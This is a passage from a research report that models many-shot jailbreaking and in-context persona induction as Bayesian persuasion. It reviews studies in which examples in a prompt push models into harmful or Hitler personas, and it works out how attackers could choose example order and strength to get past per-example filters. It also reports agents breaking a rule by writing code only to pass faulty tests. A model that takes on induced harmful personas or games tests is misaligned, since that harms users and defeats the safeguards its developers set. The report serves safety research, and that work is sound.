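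Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for Bayesian updating inside five language models. Their prompts contained up to eight words labelled positive or negative, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian uncertainty. In four of the models, the internal state moved along a single direction as examples accumulated, and its position tracked that uncertainty. The movement largely disappeared when they shuffled the labels. The models' own uncertainty differed from the exact value by 0.23 bits in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 bits in the much smaller Pythia-410M (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip). Small transformers trained on tasks with known answers come within 0.1 bits of the exact value. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information its attention mechanism uses, was off by 0.59 bits and showed no such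 movement.

Agarwal and colleagues also removed the direction from Pythia-410M's internal state, which destroyed the local pattern but did not damage the model's Bayesian-like behaviour proportionally. They infer that the direction reflects the model's uncertainty but is not the only place where the model computes it.

### The order of the examples

If examples are exchangeable, a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whatever their order. Xie and colleagues' small models were sensitive to order, and so are newer and larger ones. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples for each of several standard tasks, with each set in ten orders. Averaged over all models and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For GPT-5-nano, order affected accuracy more than the choice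 of set did.

Averages can hide the effect of example order. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve examples left the average result unchanged but shifted the result by more than one nat, the unit of natural log odds, on half of the individual prompts. A shift of one nat can raise a probability from 50 to 73 per cent, and in the running example it has the same effect as two extra examples. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) finds that order also affects the behaviour of safety-trained models.

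Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much they cost. They measure the cost in the extra bits a model needs to encode the next observation, compared with a Bayesian, and prove that

average cost of a single order = cost of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of order

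where the last term is never negative. After 256 random zeros and ones, the total was only 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. (Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero.) The predictions were also closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a statistician who simply uses the frequencies so far, at least when there were few observations.

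The paper attributes order effects to position encoding, which gives a model the position of each word. When the researchers restarted the position count at every example, the variation due to order in Qwen2.5-7B fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers they trained without position encoding showed almost no such variation. But position is often informative, and restarting the count made predictions much worse in a task where the first example was special.

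An attacker can choose the order of the examples, so the worst order matters more for persuasion than the average. In Chlon and colleagues' small transformers, the average penalty across orders was about 0.002 bits per symbol, while the penalty for the worst order they sampled was between 0.005 and 0.010. These penalties are tiny, but they were measured on strings of zeros and ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports shifts of a nat or more, which suggests that the problem can be far larger in other tasks.

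### A Bayesian law for the learning curve

Another approach is to derive the curve that a Bayesian would follow as examples accumulate and compare it with a real one. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start with a set of tasks. Task m has a prior ρₘ and gives probability Pₘ to an example of the kind in the prompt. After n such examples, Bayes' rule makes the posterior of task m proportional to ρₘ × Pₘⁿ. The probability of one more is the average of Pₘ over tasks, with these posteriors as weights:

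P(next example | n examples) = sum over m of (ρₘ × Pₘⁿ⁺¹) / sum over m of (ρₘ × Pₘⁿ)

The version of the law fitted to data replaces n in the exponents with Kn, where K lets an example count for more or less than one full update.

With two tasks, the law is equivalent to the log-odds sum, since each example adds K × log(P₁/P₂) to the log odds of the first task. In the earlier illustration, writers with the target persona give a type A reply 60 per cent of the time, and other writers do so 15 per cent of the time. With a prior of 2 per cent on the target persona and a K of 1, the law gives a type A reply a probability of 16 per cent before any examples and 40 per cent after three.

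Arora and colleagues tested the law on small models that they trained from scratch on text from five hidden Markov models in equal proportions. They fitted it to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The typical error, as a fraction of the average value, was 0.0493. A power law, in which the remaining gap shrinks as a fixed power of the number of examples, had an error of 0.0621, and two other formulas did worse. The fitted priors were also roughly equal, as they should be for five equally common sources. (The paper also fits the law to models with up to 405 billion parameters.)

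A good fit does not prove that the models apply Bayes' rule. When the researchers fitted the four formulas to whole curves, the errors all lay between 0.0268 and 0.0279, and the Bayesian law had the highest. A logistic curve, which includes no tasks or priors, fitted best. The Bayesian law also treats all examples in a prompt as identical, and each curve is an average over many prompts. A model could therefore follow the law closely on average even if its answer to any one prompt depended on the order of the examples.

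### Ceilings when order matters

Persuasion theory can accommodate a receiver that consistently over- or underreacts to evidence. If the receiver's final belief is a fixed function of the Bayesian posterior, as in de Clippel and Zhang's work, the sender's payoff still depends only on that posterior, and the concave closure of the payoff function still gives the sender's best result. Order effects break this construction because two prompts with the same Bayesian posterior can lead to different replies. The attacker can then choose the examples' order, and perhaps their wording and format, as well as the examples themselves.

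If the effect of order and wording has a known maximum, a looser upper bound can still be calculated. The method proposed here is original. It plots the sender's payoff at each posterior under the most favourable order and wording, then takes the concave closure of the resulting curve. In the population of 1,000 users, with 100 attackers and 18 legitimate users, suppose order and wording can add at most one nat to the log-odds. A model with a 50 per cent threshold could then comply at a true posterior of 27 per cent. The p/t formula would allow it to comply with 66 users instead of 36, so up to 48 attackers could succeed instead of 18. If the maximum were two nats, all 100 could succeed.

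In the straight-line case, where compliance is proportional, one extra nat would also raise the number of successes when all 100 attackers imitate, from about 15 to about 33. Attackers could now increase the total as well as change who succeeds.

A fully Bayesian model would treat the order of the examples as part of the message. If attackers used some orders more than honest users did, the model would treat those orders as evidence that the sender was an attacker. The attacker gains only to the extent that the model responds to order without making this adjustment. The gain may also be hard to reuse, since Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another.

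## Experiments on how many examples change a model's behaviour

Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports the same pattern for ordinary tasks with harmless examples.

The power law describes the surprisal of a reply, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, four times as many examples halve the part of the surprisal that examples can remove. A plain power law levels off only after many examples. Arora and colleagues point out that formulas which also level off when there are few examples fit real language models better.

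### From the power law to a crossover point

Bigelow and colleagues get a curve that is flat at both ends by combining the power law with the sum of log odds. They assume that every example in the prompt fits the target persona. If all the examples had the same weight, the total would be proportional to their number, N. To allow for diminishing returns, the equation instead gives the nth example a weight of about A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The sum of N such weights is approximately

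A × (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ [A/(1−α)] × N^(1−α)

Writing γ for A/(1−α) and b for the log prior odds gives

log odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

The target persona passes one half when the log odds reach zero. For an unlikely persona b is negative, so the crossover point is at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

When α is zero, every example has the same weight, and the formula reduces to the earlier one, which is the distance from even odds divided by the weight of an example.

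The discount is an empirical finding and does not follow from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who gives the correct persona a prior of 2 per cent accumulates at most 3.9 nats more surprisal than a reader who knew the persona from the start, however long the prompt is. The terms A/n^α add up to an unlimited total, so a model that follows the equation learns more slowly than an exact Bayesian would.

### What diminishing evidence costs the attacker

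In the running example, the prior is 2 per cent, so b is −3.89. With γ at 0.5 and α at zero, the crossover is at the eighth example. With α at 0.5 instead, the log odds are −3.89 + 0.5√N and the crossover is at the 61st example. The first example still adds 0.5 to the log odds, but the second adds only 0.21, the tenth 0.08 and the 61st 0.03.

The table extends this original calculation to rarer personas and other values of α, with γ fixed at 0.5. Each entry is the number of examples needed to pass one half.

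| Prior | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 16 | 61 | 3,671 |
| 0.2% | 13 | 29 | 155 | about 23,800 |
| 0.02% | 18 | 44 | 291 | about 84,200 |

When α is 0.5, making a persona ten times rarer adds more than 90 to the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour, compared with about five when every example has equal weight. Lowering the prior, through post-training or other means, therefore has a larger effect on a model with strongly diminishing returns from additional examples.

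The attack needs more examples, but enough of them still overcome any prior above zero, because N^(1−α) grows without limit when α is below 1. In the earlier case, where each example had 80 per cent of the weight of the one before, the total weight was finite. A power law would also give a finite total if α were above 1. With a first weight of 0.5 and an α of 2, for instance, the total would approach about 0.82. The equation is based on the assumption that α is below 1, and experiments that stop at 128 examples cannot establish what happens after thousands.

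In practice, the length of the prompt may set the limit. A prompt with room for 10,000 examples could raise the log odds by 5,000 if the weights are constant, but by only 50 if α is 0.5 and 5 if α is 0.75. An increase of 5 is enough to overcome a prior of 2 per cent but not one of 0.2 per cent.

### The persona experiments

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires of 1,000 items each, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each item, the model answers whether a given statement is something it would say. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half the items and "no" for the other half, so a model cannot match the persona just by repeating one word.

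The researchers tested post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 25 different numbers of examples, from none to 128. For each number, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability that the model gave to the matching answer on a new item. They also tested 29 strengths of activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity and enters the equation as a shift of the prior. This produced 725 averages for each model and persona, to which they fitted b, γ, α and the effect of steering.

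The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

These high correlations were easier to achieve than they may appear. The researchers held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, not numbers of examples, so the equation had already been fitted to prompts of every length. The results support the claim that the effects of steering and examples add up in log odds, but they don't show that a developer could use tests with ten examples to predict a model's behaviour with 100. Many of the averages are also close to 1, because the models adopted the personas fairly quickly, and on such data even a formula that only separates low probabilities from high ones will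 have a high correlation.

Bigelow and colleagues deliberately picked personas with behaviours they expected models to show rarely at first but almost always within 128 examples. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how common such behaviours are, or about unwanted behaviour that 128 examples would not bring out.

The equation also worked outside this group. For traits that models already have more strongly, such as an interest in science, the held-out correlation was 0.87. In another test, the examples mislabelled sentences from financial news by consistently rotating the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The correlation was 0.96, but the model needed substantially more examples than for the personas. This fits the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new mapping, although the study was not designed to test it.

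### Larger models and rival formulas

Larger models may need fewer examples. When Bigelow and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, it began to match the personas after only a few examples, and the equation again predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. Anthropic also reports that many-shot jailbreaking often works with a shorter prompt on larger models, and suggests this is because they are better at in-context learning in general.

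Arora and colleagues covered a wider range of model sizes, with seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models that have 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their six sets of examples were two multiple-choice reasoning tests (one on commonsense knowledge and one on logic), the three questionnaires on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and a set of requests that models should refuse. For each model and set, they built 50 prompts that filled the model's context window.

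Arora and colleagues then fitted the same four formulas they had tried on small models. The average error, as a fraction of the average value, was 0.160 for a logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for a power law that levels off at both ends and 0.168 for a plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The shape of the curves therefore gives little reason to prefer a Bayesian explanation, and they say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

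The averages combine sets with very different errors. On the three questionnaires, the Bayesian law's error for the 405-billion-parameter model was between 0.008 and 0.015. On the harmful requests, its error ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the error was larger than the average value the law was meant to predict. The errors on harmful requests may be high partly because they are divided by a very small average probability. Even so, the formulas predict answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire much better than they predict compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to what an attacker wants.

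The prompts were also short by current standards. The models in the study had context windows of 4,000 to about 8,200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers discarded the last tenth of each window because many models performed worse there.

In the fits by Arora and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B, the factor K, which measures how much of a full update each example provides, was 0.026 for narcissism, 0.067 for Machiavellianism and 0.064 for psychopathy. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that narcissism needed more examples than the other personas on this model, and suggest that its examples carry a weaker signal. Both teams drew on the same collection of questionnaires, so their agreement tests the fitting method more than the data.

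### The curves as an attacker's payoff

The curve shows an attacker's chance of getting the kind of reply they want for each number of examples. The chance rises slowly at first, then steeply around the crossover point, and then levels off, after which further examples barely increase it.

A developer who tests only the slow part could be badly misled. In the running example with constant weights, the unwanted persona has a probability of 8 per cent after three examples and 89 per cent after twelve.

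How sudden the rise looks depends on the scale of the graph. Bigelow and colleagues plot their curves against N^(1−α), and note that a logarithmic scale also makes the change look sudden. On a linear scale, diminishing returns spread the rise over more examples. In the running example with an α of 0.5, each example from the second to the 61st adds between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, so there is no sudden rise. An attacker facing such a model gains steadily from every additional example, and a developer has no initial range of examples that can be treated as safe.

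Applying the theory of persuasion requires a different graph, which plots the payoff against the model's belief. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a matching answer equals the posterior for the persona. This makes the graph a straight line, so attackers cannot raise the expected number of successes. The data would fit equally well if the odds of a matching answer were the square of the posterior odds, because halving both b and γ would then produce the same curve. In the invented population of 1,000 users, the cap is 18 successes under the first assumption and about 22 under the second.

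A third possibility is that the model's behaviour changes at a sharp threshold, reached after a different number of examples for each prompt. The average over 100 prompts would still rise smoothly, even though each individual response was a step, and the cap for a step is 36. To find out which cap applies, researchers would need to measure belief separately from behaviour and look at individual prompts.

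### Belief or copying

An S-shaped curve might come from copying rather than from beliefs about personas. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This copying can also produce a sudden improvement as the prompt grows.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations with a harmless task. They arranged 16 words in a grid or in a ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences that moved at random from each word to one of its neighbours. The model had to predict a valid next word. In some contexts the researchers mixed stretches from the grid with stretches from the ring, and they fitted a version of Bigelow and colleagues' equation to the results.

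The crossover for the grid came later as the share of ring text grew. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this delay as competition between two hypotheses, which simple copying would not produce. But a larger share of ring text also leaves less grid text in a context of a given length, which would delay the crossover under either explanation. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which has 24 connections, than for the ring, which has 16, as expected if the model favours simpler structures.

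The researchers also took the model's internal activity after a grid context and inserted it while the model was processing a ring context. The model's predictions shifted towards grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring context. But the shift for those pairs appeared only in the later layers, and the researchers conclude that structure inference and copying operate side by side.

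In the attack, an example's weight depends on its likelihood ratio if the model follows Bayes' rule, but on how closely it resembles the text the model is about to continue if the model is copying. The questionnaires partly control for copying by balancing "yes" and "no" answers, but a model could still copy the answer to a similar earlier item.

### Random examples and chosen ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers drew examples at random from a uniform pool in which every example fitted the target. The curves therefore show what an attacker achieves by adding more examples of average quality. The theory of persuasion limits what an attacker could achieve with the best possible set of examples, which the curves don't show.

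The equation suggests that the difference could be large. If selection doubled γ from 0.5 to 1, the crossover in the running example would fall from eight examples to four with constant weights, and from 61 to 16 with an α of 0.5. Diminishing returns make quality more valuable relative to quantity, because early examples count for much more than late ones. These figures were calculated for this report, and no experiment described here measures how far selection can raise γ.

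The persona experiments also don't include prompts in which some answers fit the target and others don't. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues extends to such prompts by subtracting the number of answers that don't match from the number that do. If three quarters of the answers matched, the net evidence would be half as large as if all of them did, and the running example at an α of 0.5 would need 243 examples instead of 61. An attacker who imitated the mixed conduct of sincere users to avoid suspicion would therefore need a much longer prompt. The equation fits uniform prompts well, but that doesn't establish how mixed evidence affects real models.

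### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. The clearest evidence on newer models comes from *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether a few examples of bad advice on one subject make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect is harder to produce than a match on a questionnaire, because the behaviour has to spread beyond the subject of the examples.

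Gemini 3.1 Pro, given eight examples of risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers to an average of 31 per cent of the unrelated questions across ten sets of examples. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rate was below 1 per cent. A sum of weights that depended only on the examples' content would not predict this gap.

Other models responded very differently. The rate for Grok 4.1 was about 11 per cent, and for Kimi K2.5 it was below 2 per cent with financial advice and 6 per cent with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. The test of these last three used only 32 answers per condition, so it could have missed a rate of several per cent, and there may be a crossover point beyond the number of examples tested. But Liu and colleagues also tested several open-weight models with up to 128 examples and found no consistent effect, and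 most of those models refused or became incoherent. The earlier finding that larger models often need fewer examples is therefore a poor guide to newer models, whose developers may have trained them against such prompts.

Instructions can matter as much as examples. In experiments for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33 per cent broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty and so held no examples. The cause was a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When 68 agents working alone received this sentence and an empty record, 30 of them (44 per cent) broke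 the rule. The rise from 7 to 44 per cent is about 2.4 in log odds, nearly as much as five examples of weight 0.5 would add.

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effect eventually shrank as the number of examples grew. In one series of tests with financial advice, Liu and colleagues found that the rate fell from about 40 per cent with two to eight examples to 27 per cent with 16 and 8 per cent with 64, as refusals became more common. The equation cannot produce this decline, because every matching example raises the log odds. The series used a single set of examples, so the cause could be the particular examples added later or the length of the prompt.

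A sophisticated receiver could also produce this decline. If all 100 attackers in the invented population imitate the 18 legitimate users, the posterior probability that a prompt comes from a legitimate user is 15 per cent. If attackers are also ten times as likely to send 64 examples, that probability falls below 2 per cent for a prompt of that length.

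## Experiments with examples that are harmless one by one

In the persona questionnaires, every example displayed the conduct that the attacker wanted, so a filter looking for that conduct could catch them. An attacker can try to avoid the filter by sending only examples that look harmless individually. The attacker could already send such examples, so this restriction can't strengthen the attack, but it may weaken it only slightly, because even a remark about music is evidence about the persona if one persona would make it more often than another.

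### Harmless facts about a notorious person

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with prompts full of true facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. Each fact was written as a question with a first-person answer. None was a political or ethical statement, and no single fact was meant to identify him.

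After giving the model a varying number of facts, the researchers asked it one of ten questions. Five were about identity, such as its name and year of birth. The other five were open questions unrelated to the facts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations. A second model judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the open answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

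Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts and in nearly all of them after 15, following the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues. Its alignment score on the open questions fell from about 92 to 53. The post also reports 20 to 30 per cent alignment at 32 facts, without reconciling the two figures. GPT-4.1's rate of identifying as Hitler levelled off at about 90 per cent, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

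The five open questions probably exaggerate the change. In one, the model has to choose historical figures for a dinner party, and almost any answer in Hitler's character would score badly. On a broader set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science and AI's place in society, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74.

Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama before it changed, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. But which model was more susceptible depended on the persona. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, yet after a single example it answered as the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film 44 per cent of the time. Llama did so only about 30 per cent of the time after 32 examples.

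Three other sets of examples, which listed German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change in persona, even with 90 examples.

Six facts is also an unusually low crossover point. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and some invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model identified as the persona 10 per cent of the time after six facts, 25 per cent after ten and 50 per cent after 32. The average combines very different adoption rates, between 80 and 100 per cent for the more famous characters and zero for more obscure ones.

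### Why one persona beats many exceptions

Berczi and colleagues explain their result with Bayes' rule. A model could attribute the strange answers in the prompt to an assistant that makes a separate exception for each question but otherwise answers as usual, or to a single character that gave all of them. The character may be much less probable than any one exception, but its probability counts only once, whereas the probabilities of the exceptions multiply.

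Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exception has a probability of one in ten, the persona has a prior probability of one in a million, and the persona would certainly give every answer in the prompt. After three facts, the exceptions are still a thousand times as probable as the persona. After six, the two explanations are equally probable, and after nine, the persona is a thousand times as probable as the exceptions.

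Once the persona is the better explanation of the examples, it also affects answers unrelated to the facts in them. The prompt has established only who is speaking, but the model has already learned from its training text what such a person would say about other subjects. Hitler's birthplace is a harmless fact, but an ordinary assistant would not give it as its own, so an answer that does so shifts the odds toward the persona. The recipes could never shift the odds between the cook and the poisoner, because both would give the same ones.

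The account may also explain why obscure figures fail. A model with little information about a person can't assign especially high probability to that person's habits under the persona, so the facts have almost no weight. For the cities, dishes and bird names, Berczi and colleagues suggest that no coherent character stands behind the examples. That can't fully explain the result for the birds, because the character is available to some models. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on archaic bird names does make a model speak like someone from the nineteenth century. Perhaps each bird name has too little weight for 90 of them to matter in a prompt.

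### A persona confined to tagged questions

In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace. They put a formatting tag around only the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same tag, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without the tag, it stayed closer to its normal assistant persona. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the pattern, so the tag has no special connection with Hitler.

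The model behaved as though it kept one posterior for tagged questions and another for untagged ones. If it had added up all the evidence in the prompt, the two kinds of example would have moved its posterior in opposite directions, and that posterior would have been the same for every question. A developer who tested this prompt only with untagged questions could conclude that nothing was wrong.

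Fine-tuned models can have the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common remedies for models trained on bad behaviour, such as mixing harmless data into the training or training on more of it afterwards. These remedies seemed to remove the misconduct, but it came back when the test questions included cues from the original training.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general account that fits these results. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, because predicting text requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, the way to predict what a chatbot will do is to ask what sort of character the Assistant is. They credit the idea to earlier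 writers and aim to name it, collect the evidence and work out its consequences.

Some evidence for the persona account comes from how models generalise. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, although the training data contains no such statements. On this account, the insecure code is evidence of a malicious author. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same code is evidence only of obedience, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear.

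Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers studying GPT-4o found a pattern that controls this kind of misbehaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and exists even before post-training. It concludes that post-training steers a model towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there, much as a prior would.

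Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The Assistant might be a persona used by a system with its own goals, or the system might be a neutral simulator whose only goals are those of its characters. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing personas, which could favour whichever one keeps users engaged. An attacker's examples would then compete with that mechanism rather than with a prior.

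Strings of near-gibberish found by automated search fit the account poorly. They can make models comply with harmful requests, but it is hard to see what they reveal about anybody's character. Marks and colleagues think that these strings exploit faults in the model that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. If so, the strings don't work as evidence, and the theory of persuasion does not cover them. Marks and colleagues also warn that the parts of a model that post-training has left unchanged may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is. They expect that much more post-training could weaken the account, although they did not notice this in 2025.

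### Narrow bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Bad financial advice is less innocuous than a person's birthplace, but a filter designed to catch violence or hatred could easily miss it. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples of this sort in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions without further training. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

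The experiments of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, help to show what the examples are evidence of. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, reckless advice about extreme sports had about as much effect as reckless financial advice. After such examples, the model told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their remaining social support. The effect persisted when the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. After financial examples, 29 per cent of answers to the remaining 35 questions were misaligned. Even examples that stated common false beliefs, included as a non-harmful comparison, raised the rate by 16 percentage points more than the same text presented as documents.

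The researchers then varied the content and the framing separately:

| Text in the prompt | Model asked to continue in the same manner? | Misaligned answers after financial text | Misaligned answers after sports text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | No | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful advice | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice of the same length | No | 0% | 0% |
| Safe advice of the same length | Yes | 0% | 0% |

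Neither harmful text nor the request to continue was enough alone. A persona account can explain this, since bad advice in an example reply is evidence about the character the model should speak as, whereas in a document it is evidence about who wrote it. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same results.

Models also differ in how much the apparent source of the examples affects them. When the harmful financial advice appeared as the model's own earlier replies, with a request to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35 per cent of the time. When the same advice appeared as the output of a software tool, the rate was below 2 per cent. Gemini responded about equally to both.

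### Personas carried by yes and no

Examples can look even more harmless than biographical facts. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) used nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies if magnets learned origami. He prompted a model to act either as an aligned persona or as one that gives bad advice in a single area. After the model had answered some safety questions in that role, he measured how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" on each nonsense question. He then copied the questions on which the two personas differed most, with one persona's answers, into a new prompt that did not mention the persona.

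In Mistral Small 24B, misaligned replies to safety questions were relatively more probable when the yes-or-no answers in the context came from the misaligned persona than when they were random. The effect extended to areas of advice other than the original one. Both conditions used the same yes-or-no questions, so only the pattern of answers could have carried the information.

This shows that the channel exists, but not that it is much use to an attacker. Radmard measured shifts in the probabilities of prewritten replies, not how often the model misbehaved, and he needed the model's exact probabilities to select the questions. The results were also uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area. In the Mistral model, the effect reversed when Radmard removed the persona's instructions before collecting the yes-or-no answers.

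### Is the model only playing a role?

A commenter who tried to replicate part of the work by Berczi and colleagues raised the main objection to it. Given 15 facts in a single message, Llama 3.3 70B remarked that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. In another reply, it described in the third person what views that person would probably hold. The commenter suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a role and had not changed its view of who it was.

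Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and agreed that personas induced by examples are "largely role-play". They still regard this as a kind of persona selection, because many models take on the character's typical behaviour along with its name. They suggest that the difference from fine-tuning may be whether the model is aware of playing a character.

Later measurements support the concession. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They applied it to claims that are false today but that the historical persona would have believed, such as Darwin's probable belief that light travels through an ether. After 32 facts about the persona, these claims scored slightly better than falsehoods the persona would have rejected, but the model's internal activity still marked them as false. (The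 classifier may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds.)

The researchers also had models assert such a claim in character and then asked them whether they were sure. Llama models fine-tuned to speak as the persona defended the claim only 14 per cent of the time, and often withdrew it while staying in character. A Llama model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time.

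A model that adopts a persona's name doesn't seem to adopt its values to the same degree. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully they adopted a persona and how much more harmful their conduct became. Given 32 examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and scored 0.48 for adoption but only 0.09 for the change in conduct. It still refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When given a short instruction to be Voldemort and stay in character instead, it scored 0.99 and 0.64. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed in response to examples. Most of these scores come from only eight samples per test, though the GPT-4.1 scores for Voldemort come from 32.

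The objection leaves the comparison with Bayesian persuasion largely intact. A model that correctly infers "this user wants me to answer as Hitler" has updated its belief about the state, which here is the persona the text calls for. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such an inference. It estimates from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B how far the model has settled on a persona. The estimate rose from 0.33 to 0.95 as statements typical of a psychopath accumulated in the prompt. This estimate comes from the layer that separated the personas best, so it may overstate the effect.

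The objection does show that a model's beliefs cannot be read directly from its behaviour. A model can be nearly certain which character a prompt calls for without accepting that character's claims about the world or being willing to act as the character would. The identity curve therefore overstates what an attacker gains, because someone who wants harmful help needs the model's conduct to change, and GPT-4.1's conduct changed much less than the name it gave. But role-play is not automatically safe, because harmful instructions work equally well whether or not the model was acting when it wrote them.

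### Which personas are reachable, and what a filter would miss

Harmless examples can bring out famous characters with distinctive biographies in models that adopt personas readily. They have failed with obscure people and with loose collections of facts, and they had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the conclusion Berczi and colleagues draw, which is that any persona well represented in training text is potentially reachable through the right context. These studies also have not established how often a persona reached in this way would help with a seriously harmful request.

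A filter that judges examples one at a time offers little protection against reachable personas. Most such filters look for harmful content, and a person's taste in music contains none. Even an ideal filter that measured every example's weight exactly would be of limited use. This report's own calculation uses the running example, in which eight examples of weight 0.5 are enough. One such example raises the posterior from 2 per cent to only 3.3 per cent. If the filter rejected every example that would by itself raise the posterior above 3 per cent, examples with a weight of 0.41 would still pass, and the attacker would need ten instead of eight.

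This kind of filter is weakest against the rarest personas. Suppose a persona has a prior probability of one in a million, and the filter rejects any example that would by itself raise that probability above 1 per cent. An example can then multiply the odds by 10,000 and still pass. Two independent examples of that strength would raise the posterior to 99 per cent.

Judging the examples as a set is better than judging them one by one, but it is harder. Pupils and quiz writers also send lists of facts about Hitler, although they seldom write them as the model's own first-person answers. In a prompt with tags, half of the examples support the normal assistant, so a filter that averaged over the prompt could miss a persona that appears only when the final question has the tag. The filter would have to infer which persona the whole prompt supports for the final question, which is the same inference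 the model makes.

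## Experiments on whether people and models discount selected evidence

If all 100 attackers imitate the 18 legitimate users, they all succeed against a naive model and all fail against a sophisticated one with a 50 per cent threshold. We can't tell from the theory which kind of receiver a language model resembles. Economists have studied the same question in laboratory experiments on people, which could be adapted to models.

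### People who know that someone chose the evidence

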